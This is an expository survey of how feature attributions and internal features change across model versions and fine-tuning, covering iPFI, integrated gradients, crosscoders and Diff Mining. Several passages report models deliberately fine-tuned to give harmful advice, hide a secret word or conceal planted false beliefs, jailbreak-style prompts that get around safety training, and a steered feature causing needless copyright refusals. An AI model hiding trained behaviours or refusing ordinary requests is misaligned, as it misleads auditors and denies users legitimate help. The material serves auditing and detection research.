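Even if each update changes the explanation only a little, many updates could change it a lot. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* extends the idea behind Meyer and colleagues' second step to a series of versions. If attributions vary smoothly with the parameters, small parameter changes produce small attribution changes from one version to the next. But the paper's score averages the changes between neighbouring versions. If income's attribution rose by 0.2 points at each of 50 updates, every comparison would show only a small change, although the total change would be 10 points.

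Caraker and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 successive retrainings. The features had a correlation of 0.9, and each round added 5% noise to the data.

| Round | Rank correlation with the first version | Cumulative flips in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 92 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 161 |
| 31 | 0.18 | 193 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 207 |

By round 31, the ranking had little in common with the original. The correlation declined steadily, which suggests that the accumulating noise mattered. A new seed alone could also have lowered the correlation, since rankings of such closely related features are unstable, but that effect would probably have appeared at once and then stayed level.

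The partial recovery by round 50 is harder to explain. Caraker and colleagues attribute it to the noise "saturating". The number of flips did level off, with only 14 in the last 19 rounds, but independent noise would keep growing, and after 50 rounds it would be about seven times as large as after one. The paper gives no spread across repeated simulations, so the rise from 0.18 to 0.42 may be due to chance. The paper also lists a "max flip rate" of 0.636 at round 31, which cannot be the share of model pairs that disagree about two features, because that share is at most 0.52 among 31 models.

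Caraker and colleagues conclude that nobody should compare feature rankings from distant retrainings without first checking which features have a stable order. The advice is sensible, but one artificial dataset cannot show how quickly a real lender's explanations would drift.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* reports a less alarming result, finding that old explanations stayed about equally useful for current models. Even with frozen models, the fidelity of the explanations fell only slightly over four successive periods, though it fell for every type of model.

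The two results are compatible because four periods are far fewer than 50 rounds, and the fidelity score used only the five highest-ranked features, while the rank correlation covers the whole list. The freight study with 20 seeds showed that the top of a ranking can be stable while the weaker features change order.

### Models that learn continuously

Some models have no separate versions to compare. A model that predicts electricity prices, for example, may update its parameters after every new record. Recomputing permutation importance from scratch each time would take too much computation and require storing old records.

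Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, update the score one record at a time instead. When a record arrives, the algorithm replaces the value of feature j with a value from an earlier record and measures how much the current model's error increases. If λₜ is this increase, the new importance is

φₜ = (1 − α) × φₜ₋₁ + α × λₜ.

Suppose income has an importance of 2.00 and α is 0.01. For the next borrower, the model's error is 1 with her own income and 6 when it is replaced with an earlier borrower's. The increase is 5, so the importance becomes 0.99 × 2.00 + 0.01 × 5 = 2.03.

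α controls how quickly older records lose their influence on the score. After a sudden change, half of the old level remains in the score after 69 records if α is 0.01, and after about 690 if α is 0.001. A higher α makes the score respond sooner but also makes it noisier. Fumagalli and colleagues found values in this range reasonable. They also prove that, on average, the score's error is at most the amount by which the model's predictions have changed over the stream, plus a term that shrinks over time. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the model is changing fast and the score is most useful.

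In one experiment, the rule behind an artificial stream of 20,000 records changed halfway through. The outcome depended first on salary and age, then on education and age. The importance scores for an adaptive random forest followed the change quickly and stayed close to permutation importances recomputed at intervals. The forest also relied on commission, which is in neither rule but depends on salary.

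The choice of replacement values matters when the inputs drift. The simplest approach draws them from all earlier records with equal probability. The alternative keeps a small store of records and overwrites a random one each time a new record arrives, so recent records are more likely to be in it. In a test of both approaches on a stream of electricity data, the most important column was swapped with a random one partway through. The first approach kept drawing values from before the swap, which created unrealistic records and distorted the scores. The second approach's scores stayed close to the recomputed importances.

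iSAGE, by Muschalik and colleagues (2023), applies the same smoothing to SAGE values. For each new record, it adds the features in just one random order, using the current model. The formal guarantees cover only a fixed model and unchanging data, so the evidence that iSAGE can follow a changing model comes from experiments.

In the electricity data, one price column has no values for roughly the first 20,000 records, which provides a natural test. The model began to use the column once values appeared. Both iPFI and iSAGE showed this change, which a plot of the model's performance alone would not have shown.

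Muschalik and colleagues tested the accuracy of iSAGE on artificial streams that switched suddenly between trained models with known SAGE values. They compared it with a method that recomputes SAGE on the most recent records. With frequent switches and a window of 1,000 records, iSAGE had a mean squared error of 0.038, against 0.420 for the window method, which used 20 times as many model evaluations. With rare switches, the errors were 0.013 and 0.078. Just after a switch, the window method's scores can be badly wrong because it tests the new model on records that followed the old rule. However, it sometimes reached the correct values sooner than iSAGE. Because the models did not learn gradually, the results are weaker evidence of how the methods perform under slow drift.

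Both methods compare predictions with true outcomes, so they can react to a concept shift that explanation-shift monitoring would miss. They are therefore better suited to electricity prices, where the outcome is soon known, than to five-year loans. As with ordinary SAGE values, a jump in a feature's score can come from the data alone. An engineer can check for this by running the same calculation on a frozen copy of the model. If the feature's score also jumps for the frozen copy, at least part of the cause is in the data.

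## Token attributions before and after a language model is fine-tuned

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. It writes an answer by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers usually give an existing model a new skill by fine-tuning it, for example on several thousand medical questions and answers, instead of training a new one.

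In principle, Δφ shows which words in a prompt the fine-tuned model uses differently. But an analyst first has to decide what counts as a feature, which output to explain and how to combine attributions across prompts.

### From columns to tokens

A table has the same columns for every applicant, so averaging the attributions in the income column gives a global score for income. But the fifth token may be "chest" in one prompt and "please" in the next, so averaging the attributions of all fifth tokens is meaningless.

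One solution is to turn the texts into a table with a column for each word. Caraker and colleagues did this with posts from 20 online newsgroups and trained 50 XGBoost models. The highest-ranked word was unstable for 60% of the documents. Such a table also discards word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" produce identical rows.

The output is also longer than a credit score, since an answer of 200 tokens consists of 200 predictions, each with its own attributions. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) compared these attributions within answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Neighbouring tokens had similar attributions. But the attributions of tokens about 10 or more apart were no more alike than those of tokens from two different answers to the same prompt, so explaining the first word of an answer does little to explain the rest.

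*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) explains the probability of the whole answer instead. This probability is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. When comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, both versions must score the same answer, because they will usually write different ones.

Combining prompts is harder, and each way of doing it loses something:

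- **By word.** *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) compares the scores of words that appear in several datasets. This treats "mild" as one feature, whether it describes a headache or a curry.
- **By role.** An analyst can add up the scores of all tokens in the instruction, in the question and in the answer so far. This works for any prompt with those parts but hides the individual words.
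- **By similarity.** An analyst can measure how similar the two versions' attributions are for each prompt and average the results. This shows how much changed but not what changed.

### Integrated gradients and deletions

If the model's parameters are available, a common choice is integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For an output F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

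IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The integral averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x. In the toy loan model, income moves from 40 to 60 while history moves from 4 to 10 years. The gradient for income is 0.5 + 0.05 × history, which averages 0.85 along this line. Income therefore gets 20 × 0.85 = 17 points.

Unlike the plain gradient, this average can still give credit to a feature when the function is flat at the input, because the line also includes points where the output was rising. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, the method takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations for each output.

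A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and gradients can be computed for these numbers but not for the words themselves. The method scores each number, and the sum of the scores is the token's attribution. The usual baseline is an embedding of zeros.

Integrated gradients is also useful for comparing versions because it always gives the same attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind SpRAy's heatmaps, does not guarantee this, so LRP scores could differ between two networks just because they calculate the same outputs in different ways.

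Outsiders can't compute gradients for a model whose parameters are secret, but they can use occlusion and delete words from the prompt. If T is the fixed answer and X the prompt, the attribution of word i is

φᵢ = log P(T | X) − log P(T | X without word i).

Suppose a model gives the answer "Call an ambulance" a probability of 20%, which falls to 5% when the word "chest" is deleted from the prompt. The attribution of "chest" is then ln 0.20 − ln 0.05 = 1.39. If the prompt also mentions the heart, deleting "chest" alone may change very little, just as leaving out one of two identical columns in a table does. Deleting many random sets of words and fitting a linear surrogate to the results captures more of this overlap, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed at least 32 runs of the model per answer to do it.

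The deletion formula requires output probabilities, which not every online service provides. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also uses them and compares eight models on seven prompts.

Perturbation methods can be sensitive to small changes in a prompt. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) compared the sets of important tokens in ten prompts before and after adding one unimportant token to the end of each. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. An overlap of 0.5 between two versions of a model would therefore be weak evidence that an update changed anything.

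### What a new seed does to the words

Fine-tuning also involves random choices. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, fine-tuned pairs of text classifiers that differed only in the starting values of their final layers. For each of 16 combinations of model and dataset, they compared the quarter of tokens with the highest attributions in texts where both classifiers made the same prediction. As a control, they compared each trained classifier with one whose final layers were random.

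| Method | Overlap of two trained classifiers | Overlap of trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random selections would overlap by about 14%, so the classifiers agreed to some extent. But for the three gradient methods, most of this agreement remained when one classifier had learned nothing about the task. A high overlap between versions A and B is therefore poor evidence that both use the text in the same way. Only KernelSHAP clearly separated the two comparisons.

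Zafar and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arises partly because text is redundant. A favourable film review may praise the film in five places, and different classifiers can rely on different places. Scoring whole sentences helps somewhat. In *More Than Words* (2021), sentence scores were more consistent than token scores between equivalent models in 8 of 12 cases.

The effect of the seed depends on the task. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* compared 100 models on a dataset in which sentences of one class contained the name "John" and sentences of the other contained "James". All the models were perfectly accurate, and their LRP scores were almost identical. The paper then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class, each model's scores correlated at about 0.7 with the average of the others.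 LRP can score only words that are present, and these sentences contained no obvious word to highlight.

Even a correlation of 0.7 between one model's scores and the average of many other models' scores overstates how similar individual models are, because averaging removes noise. If any two models' scores correlate at r, one model's scores correlate with the average at about √r, so 0.7 implies that two individual models correlate at only about 0.5.

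Caraker and colleagues studied attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each token when it processes another. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 2,000 film-review sentences with five seeds. They ranked the tokens in ten test sentences by the attention each received, averaged over the whole network.

| How the models differ | Unstable pairs of neighbouring tokens | Average rank correlation |
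|---|---|---|
| Five seeds, one pass through the data | 14.5% | 0.956 |
| Five seeds, three passes | 14.5% | 0.965 |
| Ten copies with random noise added | 88% | 0.637 |

Adding random noise to a model does not ensure that the copy performs well, so the noisy copies may not belong to the Rashomon set, although Caraker and colleagues say they represent the full set. The results for the five seeds are closer to what a developer would see, and they show mostly stable rankings.

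The 14.5% is a rough figure. A word pair counts as unstable if its flip rate exceeds 10%, and with five models, it passes that threshold if just one model differs from the rest. The noise experiment used 59 word pairs, but 14.5% of 59 is not a whole number, so the total for the fine-tuned models must be different. The flip rate for "particularly" and "sharp" is 60%, so the rate must be the share of model pairs that differ, and the 40% reported for "not" and "bad" means that one model differs from the other four.

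Caraker and colleagues also caution that their impossibility theorem does not cover attention in language models, and they call these results preliminary. Attention weights are not SHAP values, and neighbouring words are not correlated columns. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that averaged attention predicts the effect of deleting text well for some models and badly for others, so a change in attention may not mean a change in influence.

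### Explaining the change itself

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that comparing explanations is not enough. An explanation of the fine-tuned model alone can't show whether fine-tuning introduced what it describes. Subtracting the original model's explanation solves that problem, but the difference may be unrelated to the behaviour change that worried people, or any other fine-tuning might have produced it too.

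They propose starting with a measurable behaviour, such as how often a model recommends urgent care. If the rate changes by more than a chosen threshold, that change is what the explanation has to account for. They set ten requirements:

| Aim | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Comparability | Measure both versions in the same way; locate the change within the model; focus on differences that accompany the change in behaviour |
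| Validity | Check that the result survives rewording and new seeds; use a placebo to rule out the effects of fine-tuning in general |
| Actionability | Test suspected causes by intervening; find something that developers can use to reverse the change |
| Monitoring | Find out when the change began; link every claim to its data and settings; state which claims are causal |

In their worked example, version A is a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on harmful medical advice using LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. On 93 prompts that described emergencies, the share of answers recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. A placebo model, fine-tuned the same way on correct advice, recommended urgent care in 36.6% of its answers, which was not significantly different from version A's share.

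They then applied integrated gradients to one representative prompt and summed each prompt token's attributions over the answer's tokens. In version B, the most important token was "headache", but it had also mattered in version A. The token with the largest Δφ was "mild", a change that an analyst who looked only at version B would have missed. When they repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds, "mild" had the largest Δφ every time.

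The result is plausible, since the harmful training data plays down symptoms. But three seeds show only that the finding is repeatable for that prompt. Ciaperoni and colleagues call it correlational and don't present it as specific to the harmful advice. Showing that would also require the placebo model's attributions. If each model's attributions were computed for its own answer, part of the Δφ for "mild" would reflect the difference between the answers. A more direct test would be to delete "mild" from many prompts and measure the urgent-care rate of all three models.

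Copying version A's internal activity at one late layer into version B raised B's urgent-care rate from 10.8% to 22.6%. This shows that the layer is involved, but it doesn't confirm the role of the word "mild".

In another experiment, Ciaperoni and colleagues treated the models as closed and added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each emergency prompt. This made version A, now a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, significantly more likely to recommend urgent care. It hardly affected version B, whose rate went from 2.2% to 3.2%. A placebo model fine-tuned on creative writing also showed no significant increase, and its response to the added words did not differ significantly from version B's, so the experiment does not show that the harmful advice made version B insensitive to such warnings.

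Given the placebo result, the experiment doesn't support that conclusion, but 93 prompts are too few to prove the opposite. The 95% confidence interval for the placebo's increase runs from −4.3 to 12.9 points, so the placebo may have been nearly as sensitive as version A.

Ciaperoni and colleagues consider the objection that developers need only test a model's behaviour. Their own case partly supports it, because the urgent-care rate revealed the problem before anyone computed an attribution. They reply that developers can't use tests to predict the next failure or work out how to fix this one. The training data may be more useful than the prompt for that purpose. When they searched the training data for examples similar to one of version B's bad answers, the closest match was one in which someone with chest pressure spreading to the jaw is told to wait a few more days.

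*TAME* (2026) traces a similar update to individual tokens in the training answers. It scales the LoRA parameters up and down and records how much each token's probability changes. The top 5% of tokens account for 32% of the total attribution in a Llama model. To test whether these tokens cause the bad behaviour, it fine-tunes a new model that does not learn from them and compares it with one that ignores the same number of random tokens. Excluding the important tokens worked as a defence in both Llama and Qwen. In Llama, but not in Qwen, these tokens included more words of unwarranted certainty, such as "completely" and "safe", than the words' rarity would explain.

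### Three ways to fine-tune one model

Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, asked whether the method of fine-tuning affects which words matter to a model. They trained language models to turn building regulations into Python scripts that check designs. Using a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, they compared full fine-tuning (which updates every parameter), LoRA, and QLoRA (LoRA on a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter).

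For each regulation, they deleted one word at a time, skipping common words such as "the", and measured the change in the log-probability of the whole script. They calculated the cosine similarity between the models' lists of attribution scores. The similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For example, the lists (2, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

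| Comparison | Regulations | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| QLoRA and LoRA | 79 | 0.451 |
| QLoRA and full fine-tuning | 79 | 0.288 |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning | 79 | 0.293 |
| 3 and 7 billion parameters | 15 | 0.355 |
| 7 and 22 billion parameters | 15 | 0.208 |
| 3 and 22 billion parameters | 15 | 0.156 |

The two LoRA methods resembled each other more than either resembled full fine-tuning (p < 0.001). In the examples Shi and colleagues show, full fine-tuning tended to concentrate attribution on fewer words.

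With 79 regulations, the gap is unlikely to come from a few unusual texts. But the p-value accounts only for the choice of regulations, not for variation between training runs. Shi and colleagues report one trained model for each method, so any general claim about LoRA would be based on a single model. If two full fine-tuning runs with different seeds also had a cosine of 0.29, variation between runs could explain the low similarity without any effect of the method. They also compare the fine-tuned models only with one another, so the results do not show how fine-tuning changed the original model.

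The comparison by size is weaker still. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, is a LLaMA model and the other two are Mistral models, so it differs from them in developer and training data as well as size. Fifteen regulations are enough to suggest that the models rely on different words, but not to show that size is the reason. Shi and colleagues note that the largest model gave special weight to "2.2 metres" in a rule about headroom in car parks. That weighting is sensible, but it is only one example, and they acknowledge that attribution scores do not measure correctness.

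### Checkpoints and released versions

Studies that compare token attributions across successive releases of one commercial model are hard to find. The closest work uses open models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines three sizes of Qwen3 and a series of checkpoints saved during the training of Olmo-3-7B-Think.

Token attributions can help explain why a model preferred a wrong token to the right one. In one case, a user asks for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest Qwen3 model writes a comma anyway. The attributions explain the comma's score minus the correct token's score, so a negative attribution means that a word pushed the model towards the correct token. The word "commas" in the instruction had a clearly negative attribution in the 4-billion-parameter model, but not in the smallest one.

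Tan and colleagues pooled the prompts by adding up the LRP scores of the instruction, the question and the answer so far. They collected errors from an early Olmo checkpoint, after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on example answers. They followed the same errors through the rest of this stage, then training on preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

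The largest change came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when the question and the partial answer began to favour the wrong token less. The scores for the instruction fell more steadily. Preference training shifted all three parts further towards the correct token, and reinforcement learning added little. Tan and colleagues conclude that training corrects errors through systematic changes in attribution.

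Their method made this pattern likely. They selected prompts on which the early checkpoint had failed, so later checkpoints had more room to improve than to get worse. The attributions also divide up the difference between the two tokens' scores, so they must usually shrink when that difference shrinks, whatever the reason for the improvement. It is more informative to see which part of the prompt had the largest change in attribution, but only repeated training runs could show whether another Olmo would have changed in the same order.

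## Comparing the internal features of two language models

Token attributions score the words of one prompt at a time and are hard to combine across prompts. To describe a whole language model, an analyst can instead look inside it for concepts that it uses in many prompts, such as refusing a request or recognising French. The analyst can then ask which of these concepts an update added, removed or strengthened.

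Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model reads. In one small Qwen model, each list has 1,536 numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that French text moves the activations in the "French" direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a layer can store more concepts than it has numbers by letting the concepts' directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, which is manageable if only a few concepts are active at once.

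A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Here a feature is a direction inside the model, not a column in a table. The encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per feature, each scaled by that feature's strength. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. The autoencoder is trained without concept labels, so people or another language model name each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the method builds on decades of work on sparse coding, and by mid-2024 researchers could apply it to models with billions of parameters.

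A convincing name for a feature is weak evidence that the model uses it. Shi, Li and colleagues cite autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values but which scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Steering is a stronger check, in which the researcher adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text and sees whether the text changes as expected from the name.

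The full list of features, or dictionary, is also too long to read, and one discussed below has 131,072 entries. Comparing two versions of a model, known as model diffing, should give a shorter list if the update changed only a few features.

### One dictionary for two models

Separate dictionaries for the two versions would be hard to compare, since nobody would know which feature in one matched which feature in the other. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to avoid this problem. It works as follows:

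1. Run the same texts through versions A and B and record the activations of one layer in each.
2. Use one encoder to turn both sets of activations into a single list of feature strengths, fⱼ(x).
3. Rebuild each version's activations from this shared list, using a separate decoder for each version.
4. Train the encoder and decoders together to reduce both rebuilding errors while keeping few features active.
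5. For each feature, compare the lengths of its two decoder directions.

If aⱼ and bⱼ are feature j's directions in the two decoders, and c_A and c_B are constants, the rebuilt activations are

ĥ_A(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) aⱼ + c_A and ĥ_B(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) bⱼ + c_B.

A feature that helps to rebuild only version B needs no direction in version A's decoder, so aⱼ should shrink to zero. The usual score is

Δnorm(j) = ½ × [1 + (‖bⱼ‖ − ‖aⱼ‖) / max(‖aⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)],

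where ‖·‖ is the length of a direction. Equal lengths give 0.5. A feature found only in version A scores 0, and one found only in version B scores 1. Lengths of 1 in A and 2 in B give 0.75. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, count features between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared and those above 0.9 as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, so a score of 0.75 belongs to neither group. The score also ignores where the directions point, and two directions of equal length could still differ.

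### How training can create false new features

The original crosscoder kept few features active with a penalty proportional to fⱼ(x) × (‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖). Minder and colleagues showed two ways this penalty can make an old concept look new.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty reduces a feature's length to zero in one version even though that version has the concept. Suppose a concept contributes 0.3 to version A's activations and 1 to version B's, and the penalty is 0.6 per unit of length. If the feature has length c in version A, the loss there is (0.3 − c)² + 0.6c, which is smallest when c is zero. For version B, the best length is 0.7. The feature therefore scores 1, as if only version B had the concept, although A has it at 30% of B's strength.

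In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, one for each version of the model. A shared feature with a strength of 1 and a length of 1 in both decoders has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two exclusive features with the same strength and length each have a penalty of 1, which also adds up to 2. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared feature, and the split makes it look as if the update removed one concept and added another.

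To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that looks new and find the multiple of it that best fits each version's activations. They then divide version A's multiple by version B's. The ratio is near 0 for a new concept and near 1 for one that is equally present in both versions. In the shrinkage example it is 0.3. To tell which error occurred, they apply the same test separately to the part of A's activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed.

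They also changed the training to use BatchTopK, an existing method for sparse autoencoders that drops the penalty on length and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features per batch of text. Short directions can then remain, and splitting a concept into two features uses up two of the limited places.

The researchers compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The original crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most failed the check. With BatchTopK, most of the apparently new features passed. One responds to personal questions and is much more active for "When were you scared?" than for "When are people scared?" Others respond to false statements by the user or to different reasons for refusing a request.

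As a further control, the researchers tested whether the new features affect the model's output. They added a set of features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Over nine tokens near the start of each answer, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δnorm reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. In the original crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. The Δnorm values there resulted from the penalty and were a poor guide to what chat training had changed.

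Even the corrected dictionary is incomplete. Using all its features reduced the divergence by 78% near the start of answers but by only 59% over whole answers, where the activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the versions as the features did. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that now activates on different texts.

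### Small changes and different architectures

BatchTopK can also miss real changes. If fine-tuning affects only a narrow topic, features for that topic do little to reduce the average rebuilding error, so common shared features take the available places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between versions. They then add a loss term that requires these features alone to predict the difference in activations:

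‖(h_B − h_A) − Σⱼ fⱼ(x)(bⱼ − aⱼ)‖².

The method was tested on ten models, each with a known narrow change, such as a false belief about baking, a habit of giving harmful advice or a secret word to hide. It found a feature that affected the trained behaviour in all ten. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and one with BatchTopK and 200 active features succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both counts).

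As a control, Kassem and colleagues ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model. Their norm score, ‖aⱼ‖ / (‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖), stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means the two vectors have equal length. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models produce identical activations for the same text. A model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a harder control. The paper's "0% false positives" means only that the method missed none of the ten models, so it does not measure the rate of false alarms.

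A feature that ranks as specific to the fine-tuned model may still affect the base model's output. Without steering, the base model's output correctly rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. When the researchers steered it with the feature from the fine-tuned model, its output supported the claim. Fine-tuning may therefore have made an existing direction easier to activate.

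Because a crosscoder has a separate decoder for each model, it can also compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, after aligning how they split text into tokens. An ordinary crosscoder rarely makes a feature fully exclusive to one model. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average norm share of 0.89, where 1 would mean fully exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for exclusive features, which only one model's decoder can use.

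With this design, a feature's place in the exclusive part is weak evidence that it is exclusive to one model, because the crosscoder must fill that part with something. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the design recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features in their real models do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They recommend using the method to find candidate features and then testing those by steering.

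Some candidates passed that test. Strengthening one Qwen feature made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square with Chinese Communist Party propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer in place of the usual refusal. In a second comparison, the researchers unexpectedly found a feature for copyright refusals in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

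Retraining the crosscoder with new seeds is a necessary control, just as retraining the model was for attributions. The broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs, but a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. Two models may still differ on a concept even if a crosscoder finds no feature for it.

### Subtracting activations and token scores

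An analyst can also compare two versions without a dictionary by subtracting version A's activations from version B's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) did this for the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the differences at each position. They interpreted the averages by converting them into related words and by steering the fine-tuned model with them. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and the steered model wrote about cakes in answer to unrelated requests.

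Unlike a token attribution, this method doesn't require a prompt about the topic that changed. The researchers tested it on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned. With the activation differences and five test prompts, the agent identified at least the broad topic or type of behaviour for 91% of the models. Without the differences, it succeeded for 39%, even with 50 test prompts.

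The traces seem to be partly a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning document covered the same topic, so a model could improve its predictions by always favouring that topic. When the researchers replaced this part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's, predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse, but predictions of ordinary web text improved in two of the three models tested.

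Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces, and even one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents made a large difference. With equal numbers of both, the agents' average grades fell below the level for identifying the broad topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a company's usual update, which covers many topics at once.

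Diff Mining, by Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, copes better with mixed data and needs only the models' outputs. Before a language model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. For token v after text x, the method calculates

Δᵛ(x) = logit_B(v, x) − logit_A(v, x).

At each position, the method selects the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token was selected across all positions. A token can be selected often even if it remains too unlikely for the model to write it. The recommended settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. The log-probabilities of all tokens would give the same ranking, because converting from logits shifts every token's score at a given position by the same amount. Both versions of the model must split text into tokens in the same way.

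Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation differences did at every mixture tested, up to two web texts per fine-tuning document, and it led the agent to better guesses. A variant that groups tokens by how often their logits rise together separated two subjects, baking and computer code, in one model. It also found a group of capitalised word fragments from the headings of the training documents.

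A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it makes no sense. With Spanish or multilingual text, Diff Mining also found colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

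Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they made these matches. An auditor without the list would learn from "Kotlin" only that the model had changed in some way related to that programming language. She would have to test the model to discover the belief that reward models penalise a particular way of writing Kotlin code.

### How much fine-tuning contributes to one response

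The methods above look for changes over many texts. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) introduces Tuning Contribution (TuCo), a measure of how much fine-tuning affects the processing of a single prompt. The measure relies on each layer of a language model adding its output to a running total.

Let xₗ be version B's running total when it reaches layer l. The method gives the same xₗ to layer l of both versions and splits version B's output into two parts:

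- Pₗ = f_A(xₗ), which is what version A's layer would have added.
- Fₗ = f_B(xₗ) − f_A(xₗ), which is the change due to fine-tuning.

It then adds up each part over all layers for the prompt's last token and calculates

TuCo = ‖Σ Fₗ‖ / (‖Σ Pₗ‖ + ‖Σ Fₗ‖).

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute values. If the two totals have sizes 6 and 2, TuCo is 2/8, or 0.25. But if fine-tuning adds 2 in one layer and subtracts 2 in a later one, TuCo is 0, even though both layers changed. The theoretical bound that inspired the measure avoids this by using the largest ratio reached at any layer. Nuti and colleagues use the final totals so that the shares of the two parts add up to 1.

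The fine-tuning part was multiplied by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 to check that it matters. In Llama 2 13B, increasing it by a quarter raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. TuCo was higher for chat prompts than for web text, and using it to tell the two apart gave an AUC of at least 0.89 for eight of nine models, but only 0.63 for the ninth. In several models, TuCo was lower for prompts designed to get around safety training.

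Comparing only the final activations can lead to a different conclusion from TuCo. As a prompt included more examples of refusals, the final activations of the two versions of Llama 2 7B at first became more similar, while TuCo rose. Fine-tuning can therefore affect the processing more even as the final activations converge. TuCo measures the relative size of that effect but doesn't identify the concept involved, so a developer would use it to choose prompts for closer study.

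### Is internal access necessary?

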